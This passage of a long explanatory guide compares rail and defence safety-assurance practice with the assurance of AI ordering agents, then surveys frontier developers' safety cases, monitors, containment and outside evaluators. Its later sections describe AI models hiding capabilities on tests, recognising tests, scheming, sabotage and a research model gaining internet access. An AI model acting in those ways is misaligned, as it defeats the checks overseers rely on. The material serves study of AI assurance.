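5. If nobody can tell which internal parts contribute to the danger, count the equipment's entire failure rate as dangerous.
6. Plan for changes to the product, for example by disabling automatic updates.

The option of forcing a safe state from outside matters most for AI, since it doesn't require anyone to understand the component's internal workings.

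### Who judges the case

EN 50129 does not allow a system's designer to verify or validate it. The independent safety assessor must be outside the project team and must not report to its manager, but may work for the supplier or the railway. The assessor decides whether the project followed the standard, managed safety adequately and produced a system fit for its purpose. Besides reading documents, the assessor may conduct interviews, carry out inspections and watch tests.

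The safety authority authorises the system to operate. The railway duty holder is accountable for running the railway, which makes it the nearest equivalent of an agent's deployer. It remains accountable even if an assessor has approved the case.

### The Cambrian Coast failure

In October 2017 a component on the Cambrian lines in Wales failed after passing through this kind of review. A control computer there sends instructions by radio to a screen in each train's cab, and a separate subsystem called GEST supplies the computer with temporary speed restrictions. Seven were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough warning of a train.

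Late on 19 October the control computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. The restart erased the temporary speed restrictions from its memory, and GEST failed to resend them. The signallers' display wrongly showed them as loaded. The next morning four trains ran without the restrictions, and one went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported the fault, and there was no accident.

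The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had planned for a failed upload. The speed data needed SIL 4 but GEST was designed only for SIL 2, so the supplier relied on signallers to compare the display with a printed list after every restart. But the same piece of GEST's software handled both the upload and the display, so when it stopped, the restrictions did not load and the display kept showing the old ones. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail.

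A calculation with invented probabilities shows how much the design depended on the check being independent. Suppose 1 upload in 10,000 fails, and signallers overlook 1 failed upload in 1,000. With 12 restarts a year and an independent check, undetected failures would occur at a rate of

12 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is well within the trackside share of 10⁻⁹. But if every failed upload also leaves the old data on the display, the check catches nothing:

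12 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.2 × 10⁻³ per year ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The rate is now about 140 times the trackside share, even though the signallers are just as careful.

RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the software. Engineers reproduced the failure on a laboratory replica, but nobody could confirm the cause, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

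### What went wrong with the safety justification

GEST had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo STS had adapted it from software for a Spanish line, and based GEST's safety documents on those for a French high-speed line, with an analysis of the differences. The safety report stated that the French version met its safety requirements, but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French project later changed the control computer to store restrictions in memory that survives a restart. The same change would have prevented the failure in Wales, but Ansaldo STS considered it unnecessary there because the signallers checked the display.

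The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised a finding in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo STS replied that the French client, the national railway SNCF, had not required a product safety case. Ansaldo STS instead sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. SNCF had raised five issues about GEST in that review, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed its finding while the French system was still under development.

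The client's checks did not catch the problem either. Network Rail, which owns the line, countersigned the safety report, and its review panel was responsible for accepting the case. RAIB thinks Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the detailed requirements. Another body checked the signalling against European interoperability rules, but it did not have to look closely at GEST, which those rules did not cover.

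RAIB concludes that a rigorous generic product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi, which now owns the supplier, told the investigators that nobody could have written one for a product based on commercial hardware and software. Even so, the supplier could have written down the assumption that the display and the control computer received their data by separate paths. The documents required the two to agree, but none explicitly required separate paths. The developers in Spain were probably unaware of the need for them. An application condition requiring them would have given the assessor and Network Rail something definite to check.

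After the incident, signalling staff began to verify the restrictions with a separate data logger, which gave them a check independent of GEST's display. One of RAIB's five recommendations concerned a permanent technical solution. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, Stewart (2024) informed RAIB that the rail regulator had closed that recommendation in March 2024, more than six years after the failure.

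### What rail has done about machine learning

The rail industry has not yet settled how to certify a component that learned its behaviour from data. EN 50716 lists AI and machine learning among techniques for designing software. It makes no recommendation for or against them at Basic Integrity and is more restrictive for safety functions. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would clarify these provisions without changing the fundamental technical requirements. The drafters argue that standards for checking machine learning in safety-critical systems are too immature to justify looser rules.

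The amendment would give examples of AI in functions that are not safety-critical and clarify that the table does not strictly apply to support tools, such as programs that help engineers write or test software. An AI system that helps test signalling software would come under the separate rules for tools, while one that decides whether a train may proceed would face the restrictions on safety functions.

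The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022, has worked on a safety argument for driverless regional trains that use machine learning to detect obstacles. Its problem is narrower than the depot's because the project's partners could define the detector's task and choose its training data, which a company renting a language model cannot do.

Neither effort gives the railway an agreed way to assign an integrity level to a trained model. In conventional development, engineers turn written requirements into a design and the design into code, and check each stage against the one before. Much of the usual evidence doesn't exist for a trained model, because it has no comparable design documents between its requirements and its behaviour.

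### How far the method works for agents

The rail method suits some of an agent's parts much better than others. The depot's parts supplier could publish a fixed version of its ordering interface, list the known hazards and issue conditions such as ORD-07. The hosted model is harder to fit into the scheme:

| What the rail method needs | What a hosted model usually comes with | What the depot can do |
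|---|---|---|
| A fixed version | A version name, under which behaviour may still change | Record the name, repeat its trials and negotiate notice of changes |
| A specification | A description of the interface, but no full account of how the model will respond | Specify the ordering task and test the agent on it |
| Dangerous failures and their rates | General evaluations that the developer chose | Measure errors on its own tasks |
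| Conditions linked to hazards | Terms of use and general advice | Derive its own conditions from its hazard analysis |
| Access to evidence for an assessor | Published summaries | Request access, and treat the model as unassured if the developer refuses |

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) conclude that customers would benefit from component safety cases for frontier models, but that developers do not currently provide them. The depot is then in much the same position as Lloyd's Register Rail, because it needs a safety case for the product but may receive somebody else's review of a different use.

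The black-box rules are more useful to the depot, though the model doesn't fully meet them either. The depot can't disable the developer's updates, and it has to estimate the failure rate itself. But it can add controls against some failures. A spending cap can block an oversized order. An alarm two hours after a fault report leaves a buyer two more hours to order a part before the delay counts as a harmful omission. An order for the wrong part at a normal price is harder to catch, because neither the cap nor the alarm checks which part the train needs.

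The depot can also use the rule about counting every failure as dangerous to work out how much the outside controls must achieve. Suppose there are 40 wrong orders of any severity in 20,000 trial tasks, and the depot can't predict which kinds would cause serious harm. It should then assume a harmful rate of 1 in 500, which is 20 times its limit of 1 in 10,000. To meet the limit, the controls would have to stop at least 95% of the wrong orders.

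They would also have to work when the model fails. If the depot had a second agent approve each order, and both agents read the same faulty parts list, the second could approve the orders it was meant to stop.

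## See how defence accepts bought-in software and AI

Rail certification relies on each manufacturer to write a safety case that others can reuse, whereas defence ministries rely more on the contract to set out what evidence the contractor must produce. They also name an official who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. That official is in much the same position as an agent's deployer.

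Suppose an army workshop wants the ordering agent to buy parts for its trucks. A contractor will build the agent on a model it rents from a developer. The workshop can make demands of the contractor, but it has no contract with the developer.

### What the British safety standard requires

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056, sets out what contractors must do about safety. Its latest issue changed each "should" in the requirements to "shall" to avoid commercial ambiguity. The requirements apply equally to bespoke and off-the-shelf products. A product can be software or data, and one example is a "geographically distributed logistics application".

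The standard deals with reliability and operational effectiveness only where they affect the risk to life. It applies if the agent orders the wrong brake part and a mechanic fits it, but not if the agent orders too many seat covers. The ministry sets other performance criteria in separate project documents, and the workshop would have to do the same for late and surplus parts.

The contractor's safety case must show that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Two of the rules about evidence are especially useful for agents:

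- **The evidence must be diverse**, so that an error in one item does not undermine the whole argument. If all 20,000 trial orders come from last year's records, they share any flaw in those records. The contractor could add trials with a deliberately corrupted parts catalogue, and an analysis of the software that checks orders.
- **The engineering work must be able to detect counter-evidence**, meaning signs that the system may not meet its safety requirements. A trial log that records only completed orders could never reveal an omission.

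The contractor must also record its assumptions about connected systems, and the assumptions other organisations may make about its product. If assumptions conflict, the contractor must help resolve the conflict. For example, the contractor might assume that mechanics check every part number before fitting a part, while the workshop assumes that the agent has already checked it. Each assumption looks reasonable in its own document, and the conflict appears only when somebody compares the documents.

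The ministry expects different documents for different readers. A safety case report goes to the official responsible for buying the system. A safety summary tells integrators and operators what they need to know to use it safely. A short "command summary" gives the person in charge of operations the assumptions and limits that matter in use. An agent's deployer could write a similar page for the workshop's duty manager, who is unlikely to read the full case but needs to know which parts the agent may not order, how to stop it and who takes over.

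### When the evidence is missing

Defence Standard 00-056 has a procedure for evidence that the contractor cannot supply. Suppose the model's developer refuses to disclose its training data:

1. The ministry may appoint an independent safety auditor, who needs reasonable access to the evidence. If a restriction is unavoidable, the contractor must tell the ministry at the earliest opportunity. The ministry suggests non-disclosure agreements as one way round the problem.
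2. If a gap remains, the safety case report must explain why it is still reasonable to operate the system, and how to reduce the remaining risk.
3. If the contractor cannot explain this, it should raise the gap with the ministry, so that the responsible official and the project's safety committee can help.

The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Applied to the workshop's brake parts, the ranking looks like this:

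| Order of preference | Possible measure at the workshop |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Do not let the agent order brake parts |
| Substitute something safer | Use a fixed table of part numbers instead of the model |
| Add an engineering control | Have a separate program block any brake part not approved for that truck |
| Add an administrative control | Have a buyer approve each order |
| Monitor and correct | Review the week's orders every Friday |

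(The full ranking puts protective clothing above monitoring, but clothing would not help here.) Human approval is often the easiest control to add to an agent, but it ranks fourth in this table. The contractor would have to show why it could not use any of the first three measures instead.

This procedure reveals the gap early and requires somebody to deal with it. But it does not specify how much protection makes up for a given amount of missing evidence. Two contractors could face the same refusal, offer very different protection, and both comply.

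### Who accepts the remaining risk

Only the UK Ministry of Defence's "accountable person" can decide that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, though contractors keep their own legal duties. This holds even when a contractor runs the whole service, according to the guidance in Part 2 of the ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). This rule avoids the confusion that Levy and Berger found at the aerospace company.

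The official who buys a system may not be the one who operates it. The operator draws on the buyer's safety case and may write a separate one if the actual use differs. For instance, if the contractor tested the agent in a British workshop with a reliable network, a unit abroad with an intermittent connection would have to argue that the results still apply.

The division of responsibility works less well when the model changes. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor must manage the changes it controls, monitor those it can see and plan for those it expects. If a developer updates a hosted model without announcing it, the contractor cannot control the change and may not see it.

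### What the software standard adds

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), or Defence Standard 00-055, covers software and programmable hardware. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), a code of practice for ordnance, munitions and explosives, lists the standard's six objectives. The workshop's contractor could meet some of them without the developer's help:

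| Objective | What the contractor could offer | Where the rented model causes difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Define safety requirements for the software | "Order only brake parts approved for that truck" | No difficulty, since the contractor writes the requirement |
| Preserve their intent as engineers break them down | A trace from each requirement to the agent's instructions and checks | The trace ends at the model |
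| Show that the software meets them | Trial results for a recorded version | The version may change |
| Identify and reduce hazardous behaviour, including in data | A hazard analysis and a program that blocks wrong parts | Nobody has a full list of the ways the model can fail |
| Have confidence that matches the software's contribution to risk | Evidence about the blocking program | Trials alone may give too little confidence |
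| Deal with the effects of adaptive behaviour | Limits on what the agent may store in memory | The developer may retrain the model |

According to the February 2026 code, trials alone are not enough because a test reveals a software fault only if it covers the inputs and configuration that trigger the fault. The code describes a rigorous development process as the only viable way to control hazards from bugs in munitions software, and it requires more rigour for more severe hazards. This is a problem for the workshop because the developer trained the model long before the workshop had any requirements, and the contractor can apply such a process only to the software it writes itself.

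The code's advice on contracts is easier to transfer. It names two agreements that projects most often overlook before signing: which development standard the supplier will follow and how much safety evidence it will deliver. Without the second agreement, the evidence is likely to be poor or missing.

The buyer should describe the evidence by its content, because companies use different titles for similar documents. If a contract asks for a "model card", for example, the workshop could receive a page of marketing or a detailed account of known failures. Anything the supplier cites as evidence should also be available for inspection, so the contractor could not rely on the developer's unpublished test results unless the workshop's assessor could see them. The code also requires an evaluation by experts independent of the design organisation.

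### What the ministry demands of AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, adds requirements for AI. Its definition of dependability includes the system's mission, so it is more relevant than Defence Standard 00-056 to an agent whose main failures are late deliveries. It covers logistics planning but not ordinary office tools whose output carries little risk. The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks are still in development.

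**Supplier evidence.** The ministry must have as much confidence in AI from outside as in AI it develops itself. The supplier must show that it is competent and argue that any third-party software has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data, including third-party data, must be documented. Before an existing model is reused, the risk owner must have adequate information about its assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses.

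Few buyers of a hosted language model could meet the requirement about training data. JSP 936 allows a project to depart from requirements it cannot meet, provided it assesses and manages the added risk. It also warns that the ministry's teams may need to build their own extra assurance capability to make up for missing evidence. The workshop would have to budget for its own trials as well as the contractor's fee.

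**Operating limits.** The approved operating domain is the environment in which the team has shown that the AI performs acceptably. The team must test throughout that domain and at its boundaries, and must show that the AI behaves safely when an input falls outside it. The team must also restrict the AI's behaviour by place, time or function to make the risk easier to quantify.

Such a limit can replace an uncertain estimate with a simple calculation. If the agent handles 200 tasks a day, places at most one order per task and may spend up to £2,000 on each order, it can spend at most

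200 × £2,000 = £400,000 a day

A daily limit of £20,000 would reduce the worst case by 95%, however often the model makes mistakes. The workshop would need to know only that the limit works. However, the limit would not prevent omissions or purchases of cheap wrong parts.

The operator must monitor both the AI's performance and its surroundings, because either can change without the other. For example, if the army introduces a new truck, the agent may keep its low error rate on the old ones while working outside its approved domain. JSP 936 does not set how often to check, but it states that a subject expert should check outputs that support important or risky decisions. If the AI behaves outside acceptable bounds, the operator must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

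**Approval.** Each use of AI receives an "ethical risk" rating, which also covers reliability and harm. The rating determines who must approve it:

| Rating | Approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

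This system stops a junior manager from accepting a grave risk, but it rates only the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. Suppose the agent's brake orders would rate as severe without controls and as moderate with the blocking program. The decision then moves down two levels because of a control that the reviewers have not yet judged. If a common-cause failure defeats the program, the senior official will never have seen the case. A deployer could avoid this by using the higher rating until somebody independent has tested the controls.

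The directive accepts that in some applications the difficulties of assurance "will simply present too much risk", and the ministry must then not adopt AI. It gives no threshold for this decision, but it suggests that when AI replaces people, the risk of failure should be no greater than before. An AI that plans routes, for example, would be compared with the humans who used to plan them. This resembles the French GAME principle.

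### What the aviation regulator says about AI

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aviation, published the notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* in 2025. Assuring AI differs from assuring ordinary software mainly in the low-level requirements and how engineers verify them. The regulator concludes that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve these differences "without architectural mitigation". Architectural mitigation means designing the rest of the system so that a wrong output from the AI does less harm.

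For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the regulator recommends models that stay fixed after training. It also suggests safety monitors, built with traditional techniques, to limit what the whole system can do. Systems that keep adapting in use would probably leave an assurance gap. They may need a safety net, a manual override or a "kill switch", as well as limits on how people operate them. Testing cannot cover every foreseeable condition, so the applicant has to acknowledge that the AI may behave abnormally and plan for it.

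The notice covers systems that affect flight safety. It isn't aimed specifically at logistics systems, although the regulator thinks its principles may be useful there. Those principles would help with the workshop's brake parts. The contractor could develop the blocking program to a recognised software standard and give it an approved-parts list that the agent cannot change. The program would be small enough for engineers to examine in full, so the safety argument would depend much less on the model.

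This works because the contractor can identify the dangerous orders with a simple rule, but no such rule exists for deciding whether a vague fault report calls for a new part today. The contractor could design safeguards against the agent's most dangerous errors and still have little evidence that it does the rest of its job well.

### The American risk matrix

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is usually called MIL-STD-882E. Gill's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) divides the standard's process into eight parts, from documenting the approach to managing risk throughout the system's life. The catalogue entry for the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, was under discussion in 2024. According to a presentation from NDIA (2024), the US defence industry association, a working group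 had found 62 gaps in the existing standard.

Engineers rate each hazard by its severity and its probability, and read the level of risk from a matrix:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
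| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The 2012 edition classes a death as catastrophic and a loss below $100,000 as negligible if nobody is seriously hurt. Suppose the workshop's agent makes 1.8 harmful orders every 90 days, each costing a few thousand pounds. If engineers call that frequent, the risk is Medium. A fatal brake failure that they consider improbable is also Medium. The workshop's case should therefore report the severity and probability ratings as well as the label, because a manager would deal with these two risks very differently.

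Accepting a higher level of risk requires a more senior official. A representative of the system's users must also agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

### How much authority the software has

The standard treats software differently because engineers cannot reliably derive a software function's failure probability from historical data. They instead use a software control category, which describes how much authority the software has. This category and the severity of the hazard together determine how thoroughly the team must analyse and test the software.

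The categories were designed for software that controls equipment or informs its operators, so they fit an ordering agent only by analogy. The last column assumes that a wrong brake part could kill someone:

| Category | The software's authority | Example at the workshop | Work required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It has control, and nothing else can intervene in time | The agent orders brake parts, and mechanics fit them unchecked | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
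| 2. Semi-autonomous | It has control, but independent mechanisms have time to intervene | A separate program can block the agent's order | The same as for category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete its command, with independent protection against each hazard | The agent drafts an order, a buyer places it, and separate checks cover each dangerous error | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
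| 4. Influential | It informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on anyone acting on it | The agent forecasts demand for a buyer | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | It has no authority over anything that affects safety | The agent orders only stationery | No safety-specific work |

Adding the blocking program moves the agent from category 1 to category 2, but the required work stays the same because someone could still die. To reduce that work, the workshop has to take away some of the agent's authority. Having a buyer place the order would help only if the buyer really examined the order, as with Hsu and colleagues' autonomy tiers.

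If the team can't complete the tasks in the last column, MIL-STD-882E requires it to record the software's contribution to risk as High for categories 1 and 2, Serious for category 3 and Medium for category 4. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of that risk. The British standard is more flexible, since the contractor writes its own explanation of why the system may operate despite the gap.

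The American rule would classify most high-authority uses of a rented model as High risk. The workshop could not fix this just by obtaining the model's files, because engineers do not know how to review them the way they review human-written code.

### Agents that advise commanders

An agent that only gives advice is harder to assign to a category. In June 2026 the US Department of War, the current name for the Department of Defense, launched Agent Network for battle management and targeting. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The aim is to shorten the time between an intelligence discovery and a commander's decision. Tucker (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance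 of software agents in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

Commanders with little time and no other source of information may simply choose from the options a system gives them. The agents would then have much more authority than category 4 implies, even though offering options might seem to place the system in that category. JSP 936 contains a useful precaution: where AI advises an operator, the team should identify the operator's other sources of information to understand how much influence the AI has.

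Tests of such a system need to include the commanders. A trial could insert a plausible but wrong option and measure how often commanders reject it in the time they would really have. Testing the agents alone could not provide this evidence, which is one reason Richard and colleagues treat the deployed system as a separate level in their review of testing for command and control.

US defence staff also have a growing choice of outside models. In August 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its generative AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one that withholds evidence, but it adds assurance work because an agent needs separate trials on each model.

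### What a deployer can copy

A private depot has less bargaining power than a defence ministry, but it can still copy much of the contract practice. Before signing with whoever builds its agent, it could ask for these terms:

- The builder lists each item of evidence by content and delivery date, and lists separately what the model's developer has refused to provide.
- The depot's assessor may inspect anything that the builder cites.
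- Each side writes down what it assumes the other will check.
- The builder records the model version, instructions and tools of every installed copy.
- The builder forwards the developer's notices of change within one working day, and repeats agreed trials before the depot relies on a new version.
- A named manager at the depot accepts the remaining risk in writing.

The last item costs almost nothing and does not depend on the supplier. The terms about the developer are weaker because the builder can forward only the notices it receives, so if the developer changes the model without announcing it, nobody has broken this contract.

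Defence practice offers less help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Defence Standard 00-055 and JSP 936 both require confidence in proportion to the risk, but JSP 936 explicitly provides no scale of dependability. If the agent completes 20,000 trial orders without choosing a wrong brake part, one assessor may consider this enough to let it order brake parts, while another may not. They could not settle the disagreement by consulting JSP 936.

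## Read what frontier AI developers have written as safety cases

The depot and the army workshop both lack a safety case for the model itself, and only the model's developer could write a full one. Since 2024, researchers and companies have worked on safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. A customer can find useful evidence in this work, although it was written for other readers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers to explain why a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. Its definition of a developer excludes companies that build products on someone else's model.

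### The arguments proposed in 2024

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. Each needs different evidence:

- **The model is unable to cause the harm.** Evaluators give it tasks no harder than the harmful one, and it fails. They must also show that they brought out its full ability, with good instructions and suitable tools, and that it was not holding back.
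- **Measures outside the model prevent the harm.** A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, tries to get past the monitoring and restrictions. The developer must show that these measures will work as well in real use as they did in the exercise.
- **The model is trustworthy.** It could cause the harm, but it will behave as intended even when nobody is watching. The evidence has to cover many situations, including ones that the model does not recognise as tests.
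- **Credible AI advisers judge it safe.** This is for systems too advanced for people to assess, and it needs evidence that the advisers themselves deserve belief.

The inability argument is the simplest, but it weakens as models improve. Suppose a harmful project would take a skilled person 40 hours, and the longest task the model can finish would take that person 5 hours. If that length doubles every four months, the argument will hold for another

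4 × log₂(40 / 5) = 12 months

Better tools could use up part of that margin at once. A failed test is also weaker evidence about a more capable model, because the model may recognise the test and hide what it can do. The developer then has to rely on outside measures or on trust, and the evidence for both is harder to get.

The depot can't use the inability argument for most of its own risks, because an agent that can order the right part can also order the wrong one. The depot's spending cap supports an argument about outside measures, and its trial orders support one about trust.

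### From templates to company rules

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, made safety cases a research topic in 2024. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, set out the open questions, and the institute's researchers wrote worked examples. One template argued that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. It listed ways attackers might use the model, set practice tasks to represent them, and linked the test results to the main claim. A later sketch applied the argument about outside measures to an agent inside an AI company that might leak confidential data. Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), a joint report with the institute and others, dealt with models that hide their abilities and covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

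After these examples, companies adopted parts of the safety-case approach in their own rules, and OpenAI has gradually applied its rules earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, committed the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. It required safeguards during development only at the higher "Critical" level. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, also covers some models that only its staff use, if those models might get round human oversight.

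### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended this approach to training. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and the pause was still in effect. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high score. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

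卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, summarises the guidelines for a Chinese financial news site. The document must cover three technical subjects, and each suggests a question that a customer could ask:

| Subject | What the document must cover | A customer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | How people and software check the training data, adjust the automatic graders and repair exercises that reward cheating; whether the model notices tests and changes its behaviour | Could the model behave better in our trials than in real work? |
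| Containment | Layers of protection around the model and the computers it runs on; continual red-team attacks; records that nobody can alter | Could you reconstruct what the model did with our order? |
| Monitoring | A monitor that catches most misbehaviour of known kinds; a deadline for answering each priority alert | Does your monitoring cover our use, and would you tell us what it found? |

The document then goes through a review, and the checks continue after training starts:

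1. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
2. The training team responds to the report.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
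5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, staff must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

A senior leader is directly accountable for the case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI also counts safety in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. After a serious incident, staff run experiments to find the cause. OpenAI must then publish its conclusions and tell any affected third parties as soon as possible. The customer could ask to be one of the parties notified.

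The dissenting report is an organised search for defeaters, and it helps with a weakness in the vetoes. Suppose each of three leaders has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.5³ ≈ 88%

But all three read the same case. If it omits the fact that would reveal the flaw, they may all miss it, and only someone who looks beyond the document can help. Whoever writes the dissenting report is still a colleague, so this check is less independent than in rail, where the assessor must be outside the project team.

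It also works only if staff feel free to disagree. In October 2026, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and say their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only one side of the dispute, but it gives customers a reason to ask to see dissenting reports as well as the rule that requires them.

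The automatic pause is easier to verify, and the run stops by default if the team is inattentive. How disruptive it is depends on the number of false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million records of the model's work, of which 10 show real misbehaviour. If it catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, staff receive about 1,010 alerts, of which 9 or 10 are real. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 168 hours. Without enough staff to meet its deadlines, the developer would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

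A deployer could copy the pause. The depot's agent could stop ordering if nobody answered an alert within an hour. Somebody would have to take over its work, though, or the pause would cause harmful omissions.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and it does not present the documents as finished safety cases. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which it acknowledges makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. A customer who receives one of these documents should check its argument before treating it as equivalent to a component safety case.

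### What OpenAI added in November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, follows a model through research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containing the model. Once staff use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards must also address misuse by customers.

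The account also says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that its model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

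An assessor could test the 35-second claim, but it covers only the last part of a response. Suppose an agent acts every five seconds, and staff need 30 minutes to notice a problem and order a halt. The agent takes 360 actions before the order and up to 7 after it, so most of the potential harm depends on how quickly somebody notices.

These controls protect against a model that escapes or misbehaves inside OpenAI. They somewhat reassure the depot about the developer's competence, but they don't provide a figure for wrong orders. The depot would also need to find out whether OpenAI could halt the hosted service in a similar way, and what would happen to a half-finished order if it did.

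### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's framework

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's risk reports are its nearest equivalent to a published safety case. In the *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible".

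The report combines several of the 2024 arguments. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, which is an argument about trust. It was also moderately confident that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected, which is an argument partly about inability and partly about measures outside the model. Anthropic did not consider these two points sufficient, so it also examined specific ways sabotage could do harm. A separate Anthropic team and METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the report. In 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and committed to publishing risk reports every three to six months.

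Such a report shows the depot how confident the developer is that the model will not deliberately work against its users, which the depot could hardly test by itself. It is also a good example of how to write about doubt, because it shows which steps in the argument the authors consider weak. But a model with no hidden goals can still make mistakes, such as misreading a fault report and ordering the wrong brake part.

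Google DeepMind ties its safety cases to thresholds called critical capability levels. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that reaches a relevant level, and has extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach the levels for AI research. Its researchers have separately published a case that some models cannot yet scheme effectively. A customer can learn from the framework which dangers trigger a review. The company may have had no reason to write a safety case for a model below every threshold, so the absence of one is not necessarily a bad sign.

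### What outside assessors can see

A customer can rely more on a developer's evidence if somebody independent has checked it. Outside evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this testing misses risks that arise during training and internal use. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model.

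In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-level" access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects their terms, and the assessors have published some of the details themselves:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access and reporting |
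|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; some models' raw reasoning, selected tests and safety case documents; one public report |
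| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

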